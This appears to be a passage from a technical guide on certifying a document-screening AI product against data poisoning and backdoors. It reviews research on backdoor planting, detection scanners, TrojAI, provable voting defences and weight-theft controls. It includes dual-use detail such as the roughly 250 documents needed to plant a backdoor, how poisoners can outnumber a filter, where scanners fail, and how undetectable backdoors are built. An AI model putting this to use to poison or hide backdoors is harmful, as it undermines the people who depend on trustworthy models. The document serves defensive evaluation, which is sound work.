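Reading every flagged document at one minute each would take a clerk about 170 hours, or roughly a month's work, and about 98 per cent of the documents would be harmless. The screening company instead excludes every flagged document unread, which removes only 1 per cent of its training data.

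That makes the filter reasonably good at blocking poisoned documents but poor at revealing that an attack is under way. A month without an attack produces about 10,000 flags, and the month with 250 poisoned documents produces about 10,235. An ordinary change in what the collector gathers could easily cause a difference of that size, so the company would probably not notice the attack.

A second check on the flagged documents would help if its errors were independent of the filter's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 226 of the poisoned documents and 100 of the harmless ones again, so 69 per cent of the documents still flagged would be poisoned. But if the company then returned the documents cleared by the second check to the training set, it would let in another 12 poisoned ones. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a harmless document unusual enough to trigger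 one detector will often trigger another.

The evaluator should count false alarms by type of document as well as in total. Wrongly excluding ten thousand documents spread evenly over a million does little damage. If most of the ten thousand were medical reports, the company could lose nearly all its examples of them and sell a model that handles medical reports badly.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common poison is in the test. If the evaluator tested the filter on equal numbers of poisoned and harmless documents, about 99 per cent of its flags would be correct. A vendor could truthfully quote this figure, but it would badly mislead a buyer. A certificate should report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and any example that combines them should state how rare the attack is.

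### How many documents a backdoor takes

Whether 12 missed documents matter depends on how many it takes to plant a backdoor. Researchers used to express this as a percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence that the absolute number matters much more. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable values). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and on double that amount.

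For each of these eight combinations, the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. They trained each version from three random starting points, which made 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, a behaviour chosen to be easy to measure. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

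The attack did not succeed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size, and the final rise in perplexity exceeded 200. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the 13-billion-parameter model. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

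Smaller experiments gave similar results. The team taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that is, trained it further on a narrower task. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

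These results undermine any requirement that sets a maximum percentage of poisoned data, because the same percentage can be strict for a small model and almost useless for a large one. If a standard allowed poison to make up 0.001 per cent of the training text, the limit for the smallest model would be about 71 documents of the study's average poisoned length, fewer than the 100 that failed. For the largest model it would be about 1,550, six times the number that succeeded.

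A detection rate is also a percentage, so a poisoner can offset it by planting more documents. If a filter catches each document independently, a poisoner can get 250 past a 95 per cent detection rate by planting 5,000, or past a 99 per cent rate by planting 25,000. The specimen profile is right to limit the outsider to 1,000 documents, because the limit and the detection rate together determine how many get through, which is 50 at a 95 per cent rate.

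However, 250 should not become a pass mark. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a language model into a finished assistant. When they continued training on clean data, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The screening model is a classifier trained on a million labelled documents. Poisoning it may take far fewer than 250 documents or far more, so the laboratory has to retrain it to find out.

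### Retraining and measuring the harm

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) defines the two measures the evaluator needs. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger for which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly.

For the screening product, the evaluator could take 500 new documents that the model should hold, add the trigger to each, and count how many it passes. Some would pass even without poisoning, because the model makes ordinary mistakes. The evaluator therefore needs a matched control, a model trained the same way on the same collection without the planted documents. If the control passes 6 per cent of the documents with the trigger and the poisoned model passes 80 per cent, the poison has caused nearly all the difference.

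Matched controls also make tests of detectors more reliable. *TokenScanner* (2026), which tests a scanner for add-ons to image generators, trained 120 harmless add-ons for each applicable type of attack, using the same settings as the backdoored ones. Without these controls, the scanner might have scored well by recognising the training settings rather than the backdoors.

The laboratory can limit the number of retrainings by measuring separately how many poisoned documents get through the filter and how many it takes to do harm. For the second measurement, it could add 0, 12, 50 or 250 poisoned documents directly to filtered collections and train three models at each amount. That takes 12 retrainings, as many as the company carries out in a year. If 50 documents leave the attack success rate close to the control's and 250 raise it sharply, a filter that lets through 50 of the outsider's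 1,000 documents has some margin. If 12 documents are enough to raise the rate sharply, the filter does not protect the product even at its advertised detection rate.

The test must use training data in the same order as the company normally does. If the company trains on web documents first and licensed documents last, the clean licensed documents may weaken a backdoor that would have survived random mixing. An evaluator who shuffled all the documents could then fail a sound product. If the company doesn't train on licensed documents last, a test that does so could lead the evaluator to pass a bad product.

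Some poisoning has no trigger. For example, a poisoner may want the model to pass every invoice from a particular firm. The evaluator can look for this by comparing the poisoned model with its control separately on each type of document, because a change affecting one firm's invoices will barely alter the overall accuracy.

### Examining a finished model

There are two established ways to look for backdoors in a finished model, such as the language model that the company downloaded. The first, weight analysis, calculates statistics from the model's table of weights, such as averages, extremes and how strongly the columns are related. A separate program is trained on models known to be clean or backdoored to recognise patterns that suggest tampering. This is fast because testers don't have to run the suspect model.

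In trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, the scanner searches for a short addition that changes the model's answer on many different inputs. With an image, it can alter the pixels slightly and follow the changes that increase the effect. Text is harder because it consists of separate words, with none halfway between "invoice" and "contract". *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that with a language model the defender usually does not know the attacker's intended output either, and that searching for the trigger and the output together tends not to converge. The finished screening model is easier to scan because it has only two answers and the attacker presumably wants "pass".

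The table compares these approaches with the detectors for training data and with a newer kind of scanner that uses a language model's memory of its training text.

| Detector | Access needed | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers in the data | Documents and labels | Fluent poison with plausible labels |
| Outliers in internal representations | Documents, labels and the weights of a model trained on them | Small attacks, and poison that the model represents much like harmless text |
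| Weight analysis | Weights, plus known clean and backdoored models of a similar kind | Backdoors in large models, where their traces are faint |
| Trigger reconstruction | Usually the weights, and some idea of the behaviour to look for | Long or unusual triggers, and poisoning without a trigger |
| Memory-based scanning | The model files, and a model that can generate text | Poison the model does not repeat, and backdoors with varied outputs |

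A laboratory that could use only the online interface could not apply most of these methods, so the company should agree to provide the weights before the evaluation starts.

### The TrojAI tests

IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop detectors for backdoors in finished models. The programme is probably the largest blind test of backdoor detection so far. NIST ran the tests with partners and produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, text classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

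Research teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen, on machines without network access. NIST did not send out the models because teams could then have inspected them by hand. Teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, which allowed them to tune a detector gradually to the test set. For many of the rounds, NIST therefore kept a further set of models in reserve to check whether good scores carried over. A certification laboratory could do the same for vendors who return after a failure.

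The final report, published in January 2026, reports mixed results. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis worked best on smaller models when reference models were available, and was much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger reconstruction took more computing but was arguably the most successful approach. Methods that worked for images often failed for text and needed considerable adaptation. For large language models, the report describes traditional detection as obsolete and computationally infeasible.

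The conclusion about language models rests on rounds that contained only 194 of the 19,264 models, or about 1 per cent. Two rounds on classifying the sentiment of texts contained 3,672 models. If the screening company's model is fairly small, those two rounds are the closer comparison, and the outlook for detection is better.

TrojAI also showed that a fair test is hard to build. In an early language-model round, the models had learned their trigger phrases so thoroughly that they completed a phrase after its first word, which made the backdoors too easy to find. NIST then designed subtler ones. False alarms were a persistent problem because a badly trained model can resemble a backdoored one, so NIST had to make its clean models accurate enough not to be mistaken for backdoored ones.

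Some models had weaknesses that nobody had planted, which the report calls natural trojans. A model may learn to associate cows with grass because its training pictures nearly always show them together. Similarly, the screening model might learn that a certain law firm's letterhead means "pass", and an outsider could copy the letterhead. If a scanner found this, the company could reasonably say that nobody had poisoned the model, but its customers would still be exposed. The profile should state whether such a finding counts as a failure.

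NIST eventually ranked detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. This is useful for comparing research methods but not enough for a certificate, because a buyer needs the detection and false-alarm rates at the setting the company will use.

The programme largely left out methods for finding poisoned documents in a training set, so its results provide almost no evidence about the screening company's filter. The results are relevant to the downloaded model and the finished product, and they support Reese and colleagues' recommendation that organisations have a dedicated red team or certification body test models before critical use.

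### Scanners for language models in 2026

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that checks language models for backdoors by using their tendency to memorise training text. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner prompts a model with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, which can make it repeat fragments of the poisoned examples. It then picks out suspicious phrases and tests their effect. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied. Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly.

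The scanner needs no additional training and no prior knowledge of the planted behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because the true rate could still be about 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Microsoft recommends the scanner only as one part of a wider defence and warns that it works less well when a trigger produces varied outputs.

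Later tests of similar methods found substantial gaps. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose backdoor was triggered by an obsessive style of writing about a fictional series, and only one text was related to the backdoor. The experiment sampled without prompting, so it did not fully test Microsoft's procedure, but it suggests that what a model has memorised reveals little about its trigger when the trigger is a style.

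*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) applied a published trigger-reconstruction scanner to 18 models poisoned without any trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, but the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content, which might have made a human reader suspicious. It ranked the true trigger first on one publicly released backdoored model, but failed to extract the triggers of two others whose backdoors worked every time.

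ToxScreen is a broader test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. Three methods that search for a trigger through a series of small improvements found strings that made the models misbehave, but never the planted trigger. Similarly, the detectors in TrojAI sometimes mistook an ordinary weakness for a backdoor.

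A simple search did better. The researchers tried about 24,000 tokens on roughly 150 prompts each and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. However, they had put the trigger on the list, so the experiment shows only that a defender who tried the trigger would recognise it. If the trigger is a single common word, a defender could try every word in the vocabulary, but a five-token phrase drawn from 24,000 tokens has about 8 × 10²¹ possibilities.

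The evidence also conflicts on how exact a trigger has to be. Microsoft found that backdoors often respond to partial triggers, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that entirely different words could activate them. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, similar-looking triggers mostly had no effect. The difference may come from how the attacker trains the backdoor. A laboratory should therefore test a scanner both on backdoors that need an exact trigger and on ones that don't before relying on it to assess a product.

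It can do this by training clean and backdoored versions of the language model that the company downloaded, and checking whether the scanner can tell them apart. It can also use public test models, such as the Gaperon models that Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. These come in sizes of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and contain harmless triggers that make them switch language. If the scanner misses most of the known backdoors, then finding none in the company's model is very weak evidence that the model is clean. Even if the scanner finds them all, the certificate should cover only the types of backdoor it found, and should name them.

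### Response and clean-up

Because some poison will get through, the evaluator also needs to test how the company responds. In an exercise, the evaluator could report one poisoned page to the company. The company should then use its provenance record to find other documents from the same source, identify every model trained on them, and put a safe model into service. The evaluator records how long this takes, how many planted documents the company finds and how many harmless ones it removes. Some of the planted documents should come from unrelated websites, since a search by address would miss them.

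Restoring last month's model is quick, but it may contain the same backdoor if the poisoned pages were already online when it was trained. Retraining on a cleaned collection takes longer but is more reliable. Retraining works for the screening company because each month's training starts again from the downloaded model. If the company had continued from last month's weights, a backdoor could carry over even after it removed every poisoned document.

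A backdoor in the downloaded model itself is more difficult, since the company cannot repeat the original training. It can choose another model or try to remove the backdoor. TrojAI scored such repairs with a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is the attack success rate and $C$ is clean accuracy, or the score on a general knowledge test for language models. Fidelity is 1 for a perfect repair and about 0.63 for one that cuts the attack success rate from 90 to 30 per cent but lowers accuracy from 97 to 92 per cent.

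In the language-model results that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best of seven submissions scored about 0.52. Two others damaged the models, which then did no better than guessing on the knowledge test. A score near 0.5 may mean that the backdoor works half as often as before, which gives little protection against an attacker who can keep sending documents. A certificate should set separate limits for the remaining attack success rate and the loss of accuracy, as with MindSpore's pair of thresholds.

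Research on models' inner workings helps explain why repair is difficult. Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten components most involved in processing a trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Depending on the model, three to six components were on both lists, so removing them could harm ordinary use. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that internal features that reliably detect a trigger do not necessarily control the resulting behaviour, although suppressing certain other features did stop it.

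The evaluator should therefore judge a repair by running the model again with the trigger. This final test should also include variations of the trigger that the company has not seen. Reese and colleagues review earlier experiments on language models in which training intended to remove a backdoor sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Such a model would seem clean in a test that used only approximate triggers but would still respond to the exact one.

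## What mathematical proofs can add, and where they stop

A laboratory can test a defence only against attacks that somebody has thought of. For a few kinds of defence, researchers have proved that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer, whatever trigger or wording the attacker chooses. Such a proof would fill the largest gap in a poisoning test, provided it applies to the product as the company runs it.

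### Two meanings of "certified"

Researchers call this property "certified robustness" and the bound for a single input a "certificate". The developer's own software calculates the bound from a theorem, without the involvement of an independent body that a Common Criteria certificate would require. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a "certified defence" that no outsider had examined.

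Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the guarantee shows only that an answer will not change, not that the answer is right. They write mainly about altered inputs, but the point also holds for poisoning. In their example, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input gets a guarantee for every input. A screening model built to pass every document would therefore have a perfect guarantee and be useless. Cullen and colleagues also worry that companies will drop other protections because they trust the word "guaranteed".

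### Voting among separately trained models

The best-known provable defence against poisoning comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps:

1. A hash function turns each labelled document into a number, which assigns the document to one of $k$ separate parts. The number depends only on the document itself, so adding or removing other documents never moves it to a different part.
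2. The developer trains one model on each part. The program sorts the documents and fixes its random numbers beforehand, so the same part always produces the same model.
3. All $k$ models vote on each new document, and the answer with the most votes wins. A fixed rule settles ties.

A poisoned document enters only one part, so it can influence only one model. The proof makes the worst assumption about that model, namely that a single poisoned document gives the attacker complete control of its vote. By moving a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, the attacker narrows the gap by two. If the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result therefore withstands this many added or removed documents:

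$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the screening company sells a version of its product that sorts documents by type. It splits its million training documents into 250 parts of about 4,000 each. For one customer's document, 160 models vote for "contract", 60 for "invoice" and 30 for other types. The gap is 100, so the guarantee covers 50 added documents, or 49 if ties go to "invoice". An attacker who puts 50 poisoned documents in 50 different parts can switch at most 50 votes from "contract" to "invoice", which would tie them at 110 each.

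The guarantee does not cover 250 poisoned documents, the number Souly and colleagues used to plant their backdoors. Even a unanimous vote among 250 models covers at most 125. An attack with 250 documents might still fail. The hash would scatter them over only about 158 parts, unless the attacker varied the wording until each landed in its own part, and one poisoned document among 4,000 will often have little effect on its model. But this is a guess about how the models behave, and the theorem does not support it. To get a guarantee against 250 documents, the company would need at least 500 models, each trained on about 2,000 documents, and a nearly unanimous vote.

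The ordinary product can give only two answers, which makes close votes more likely. If 160 models vote "pass", the other 90 must vote "hold", and the guarantee covers about 35 added documents.

Altering a document counts as removing the old version and adding a new one, so it can affect two parts. The vote of 160 to 60 is therefore guaranteed to withstand only about 25 labels changed by a dishonest clerk. Levine and Feizi have a variant for changed labels that counts each change once and lets every model learn from all the documents without their labels. The variant's guarantee holds only if the documents themselves are genuine, which the company cannot assume about web pages.

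The company can use the theorem without a clean training set. It can count the votes of the models it has, poisoned or not, and conclude that removing any 49 documents would not have changed the answer. The theorem also covers backdoors if the company counts the votes on a document that contains the trigger. However, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. A guarantee about the training data does not protect against a phrase that fools even clean models.

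### What the guarantee costs

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column below shows how many training examples could be added or removed with at least half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Training data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Examples covered |
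|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| 50,000 small pictures | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 small pictures | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 50,000 small pictures | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

With the small pictures, going from 50 to 250 models raised the theoretical maximum from 25 to 125 but nearly halved the guarantee. Each of the 250 models had only 200 pictures to learn from, and their predictions differed too much to produce wide gaps. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from a vendor who quotes the number of models, or half of it.

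*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later strengthened the method's guarantee by changing how it reuses each example across several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproved conjecture is true and the voting models learn from as few examples as possible, no defence can beat this kind of voting by more than a constant factor. Large improvements would then have to come from models that need less data.

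Pre-trained language models fit this description, and the strongest recent result uses one. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) further trained a language model with about a billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of only 100 each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the system issue a different valid tool call, which is close to the theoretical maximum of 250.

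The 500 models chose the right tool in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for the original model. They agreed closely despite being wrong a third of the time, probably because they were all slightly adjusted copies of one model. An answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, instead of 0.3. Ghitu and Wicker note that enough processors working in parallel would remove the delay, but this would increase hardware costs. Adjusting only the last three layers made the system about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54 per cent and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

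Guarantees for longer text are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also trained models on human preferences between answers, with the data split into 20 parts. With nine examples changed, basic voting guaranteed the answer's first token for 10 to 46 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. Run-off voting raised this to between 42 and 62 per cent. The ensembles did better against an actual attack that altered 10 per cent of the preference data. In the case where a single model did worst, voting cut the attack's success rate from 49 to 6 per cent. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a test of one published attack, not from the proof.

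Other methods avoid training hundreds of models or derive stronger guarantees from them. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates how far poisoned examples could shift the weights of a single model during training. In a test on eye scans with batches of 6,000, about 600 wrong labels per batch were enough to reduce the guaranteed accuracy to that of the original pre-trained model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves the guarantee for voting by examining each model's weights, instead of assuming that one wrong label always changes its vote. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training example, can also provide guarantees against poisoning.

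*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) offers the most general approach so far. The developer trains many models on random samples of the data with random noise added, and averages their answers. The guarantee can then set separate limits on how many examples the attacker changes, how much each example and label changes, and how much the attacker alters the document submitted later. This is closer to a real backdoor attack, in which the attacker combines poisoning with a trigger. But limiting how much an example changes requires a measure of distance, which is easier to justify for images than for contracts.

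### What the evaluator must still check

A theorem applies to a product only if the product meets the theorem's conditions. With partition voting, the most important condition is that each document affects only one model, and the evaluator can test this. The evaluator adds one document to an archived month's collection, retrains all the models and compares the hashes of their weights with those from the original run. Exactly one of the 250 models should have changed. If more than one has changed, information is leaking between the parts and the bound is wrong. Like the account lockout test, this checks a rule, so a few trials provide fairly strong evidence.

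Leaks are easy to overlook. Levine and Feizi found one in code they reused from an earlier researcher. The code scaled the images in each part using averages from the entire training set. The screening product's filter is a likely source of leaks. If it flags phrases that recur unusually often, a poisoner could publish pages that make it discard harmless documents containing a common phrase. Each discarded document counts as a removal, so 20 poisoned pages might cause hundreds of changes. The company could run the filter separately within each part, but a phrase planted in 250 documents would then appear about once per part and no longer stand out.

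Rounding can also invalidate a guarantee. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found altered inputs that broke supposedly proven bounds, because the proofs assumed exact numbers while computers round them. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) found that the errors were very small in the ordinary 32-bit models it examined, and that most test images had a comfortable margin. Counting votes does not raise this problem because votes are whole numbers, but an evaluator should check for rounding errors in methods that rely on noise or distances.

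The evaluator must then compare the theorem's attacker with the one in the profile. Rose and Oprea's attacker may replace training examples but not add any, whereas the outsider in the specimen profile adds up to 1,000 web documents. Partition voting does cover added documents, and its guarantee for a vote of 160 to 60 holds against up to 50 of them. The company's filter lets through about 50 of the 1,000 on average, but even if it catches each document independently, more than 50 will get through nearly half of the time. The combined protection therefore depends on the filter's measured detection rate and is not a mathematical certainty.

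A limit on the number of documents is also a weak assumption if publishing more of them costs almost nothing. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) proposes assuming a limit on how early the attack began or how long it lasted, because an attacker cannot publish a page in the past. The screening company's provenance record contains the dates this needs, provided they are collection dates rather than dates printed on the pages.

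Finally, the guarantee may cover only part of the product. All 250 models start from the same downloaded language model. If that model has a backdoor, the attacker may control all 250 votes without poisoning any documents. Ghitu and Wicker's guarantees likewise cover only the data used for further training. Partition voting also does not prevent anyone from stealing the weights or replacing the program that counts the votes. The company should also hide the vote counts from customers, because Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can use such information to guide their search.

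### Backdoors that no test can find

Proofs can also establish limits on testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The attacking firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one.

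If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the firm can hide a backdoor in any model. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature made with the firm's key. Without the key, finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature, so no realistic amount of testing would reveal the backdoor. The proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which digital signatures also require.

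If the bank also receives the weights, the proof covers only certain small networks with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen weights. The firm runs the agreed training program on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a source with a hidden pattern. For one type of network, detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, whose difficulty also protects encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. For the other type, the proof relies on sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient program can solve.

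If these assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can detect every backdoor in every finished model. Many backdoors are still detectable, as the TrojAI tests showed. The theorem concerns a dishonest trainer, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can only poison data would probably leave statistical traces. The result therefore matters much more for the screening company's downloaded language model than for the web pages.

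*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models, but only if honest developers also scramble their models with a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow for practical use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim undetectability for ordinary image classifiers, measured against versions of the same models with random noise added to the weights.

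*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a deep network whose first layer is random and never trained can hold a backdoor that is almost undetectable. Even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell the network from one without a backdoor. The paper also shows that, in the 2022 construction based on lattices, people without the key can find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the key does, so that backdoor is still hard to detect but gives its owner no special power. None of these proofs covers a language model trained in the ordinary way, so they are a warning about what is possible, not evidence that the company's downloaded model is compromised.

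### Inspecting the training or removing the backdoor

A laboratory that cannot rely on examining the finished model can examine how the developer made it. Cryptographic methods allow the developer to prove that it ran a given program on given data. Because the attack on the random-feature networks tampers only with the random numbers, the proof must cover those too. The client could supply them, the developer could prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers could generate them together, which works if at least one is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof helps only if the client can specify the training program, and many clients hire an outside firm because they cannot.

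The screening company could use a cheaper method, since a laboratory can repeat its monthly training. The company first gives the laboratory hashes of its code and data. The laboratory then chooses a seed, a short number from which the program derives all its random numbers. It chooses the seed only after receiving the hashes because a company that knew the seed in advance could adapt its code or data to it. The laboratory later repeats the training and compares its weights with the company's. This check would expose a tampered training run, but an honest run on poisoned data would pass and still produce a poisoned model.

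The screening company cannot assume that further training will remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a developer can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but the usual training steps leave its weights unchanged. The company would probably notice, however, if its monthly training had no effect. Adding noise to each input and averaging the answers works only if the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger change.

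A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong results for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and uses the program to compute $x + u$, then $y - u$, and then the sum of the two results. Each attempt takes three calls, so it goes wrong at most 45 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over many attempts is almost certainly right. The user never submits $x$ and $y$ together, so a fault planted for that particular pair has no effect.

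They prove that similar methods work for learned models if the right answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a linear function or a polynomial. They describe this as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work for real systems. Nobody has shown that the decision to hold a contract follows such a pattern, or how to break a contract into random documents whose answers combine into the right one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) also shows that, in its model of the problem, efficient defence is impossible for types of function rich enough to hide a program's workings.

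Partition voting also neutralises poison without identifying it. It does not require the right answers to follow a simple pattern, but it works only against poison in the training data.

### What a profile should require

A protection profile should not demand a provable guarantee from every vendor. Running 250 models on every document is expensive, and the vote may be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data. The guarantee would fit better in an optional module, with conditions such as these for any vendor that claims it:

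- The vendor states what the attacker may do (add, remove or alter documents), how many documents the guarantee covers, and for what share of customers' documents it holds.
- The laboratory measures that share only on documents the product classifies correctly, and reports it separately for those it should hold. Otherwise, a model that passes nearly everything would score well.
- The laboratory adds single documents to an archived collection and confirms that only one model changes each time.
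- The vendor lists every component that all the models share, and the laboratory tests these components separately.
- The laboratory still plants poisoned documents, because an attacker may exceed the guarantee's limit.

Certification should require control over training, whether or not the vendor offers a guarantee. The vendor should record the code, data and seed used to produce each set of weights. The laboratory should supply the seed for at least one run and repeat the training itself.

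With partition voting, the laboratory can do this by sampling. Suppose a dishonest employee has tampered with 51 of the 250 models, enough to overturn a vote of 160 to 60. If the laboratory retrains 13 models chosen at random, it has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 51. That takes roughly a twentieth of the computing needed to retrain them all. Fewer tampered models can overturn a closer vote, so protecting documents on which the models are almost evenly split would require a larger sample.

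The downloaded language model needs different treatment, because the laboratory cannot repeat its training. Scanning is still worthwhile, since many real backdoors are far cruder than those in the proofs. But even if a scan finds nothing, the vendor's security target should still state the assumption that the publisher was honest, and name the publisher, so that buyers can decide whether to accept that assumption.

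## Testing controls on access to the model

The screening company has separate controls against stealing the finished model, copying it through queries, and learning from its answers whose documents the company used, because control over training does not prevent these attacks. These controls need three kinds of test. Logins, permissions, keys and logs follow rules, so an evaluator can check them as in any other product. Query limits and copy detectors may not stop a patient attacker, so the laboratory has to try to copy the model through queries and measure how good the copy is. Measures that limit what the answers reveal need a privacy test, in which the evaluator tries to work out from the answers which documents were used in training.

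### Keys, permissions and logs

Suppose the company requires two of its eight authorised employees to approve every export of the weights. The table gives a test for each rule-like control and a fault that a quick check would miss.

| Control | What the evaluator tries | A fault that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Query the gateway with no key, a wrong key and a cancelled key | A cancelled key works until the gateway restarts |
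| Permissions | Open the weights as each of the eight employees and as several others | An old backup has looser permissions than the original |
| Key storage | Look for the encryption key outside the system that should hold it | An engineer pasted the key into a settings file |
| Separation of duties | Request an export and approve it as the same person | One administrator can appoint a second approver alone |
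| Logs | Carry out 20 known actions, look for 20 entries, then try to delete one | The people who export the file can also edit the log |

A few trials of each control are usually enough, as with the account lockout. But the evaluator has to run them on every copy of the weights, because a thief needs only the least protected one.

How strong these controls should be depends on who might try to steal the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and proposed five security levels for the weights of the most advanced AI models, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The last column gives only a small part of what each level requires.

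| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control and an access log |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, and keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, and a limit on queries with the same credentials |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level attackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, and trial thefts |
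| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The profile for the screening product lists an employee who copies the weights. SL2 does not cover insiders, so the company would have to aim for SL3. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unattainable. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels, and some thought SL3 sufficient against every attacker. RAND stressed that its lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A vendor's claim to meet SL3 is therefore its own opinion unless a laboratory has checked the individual measures.

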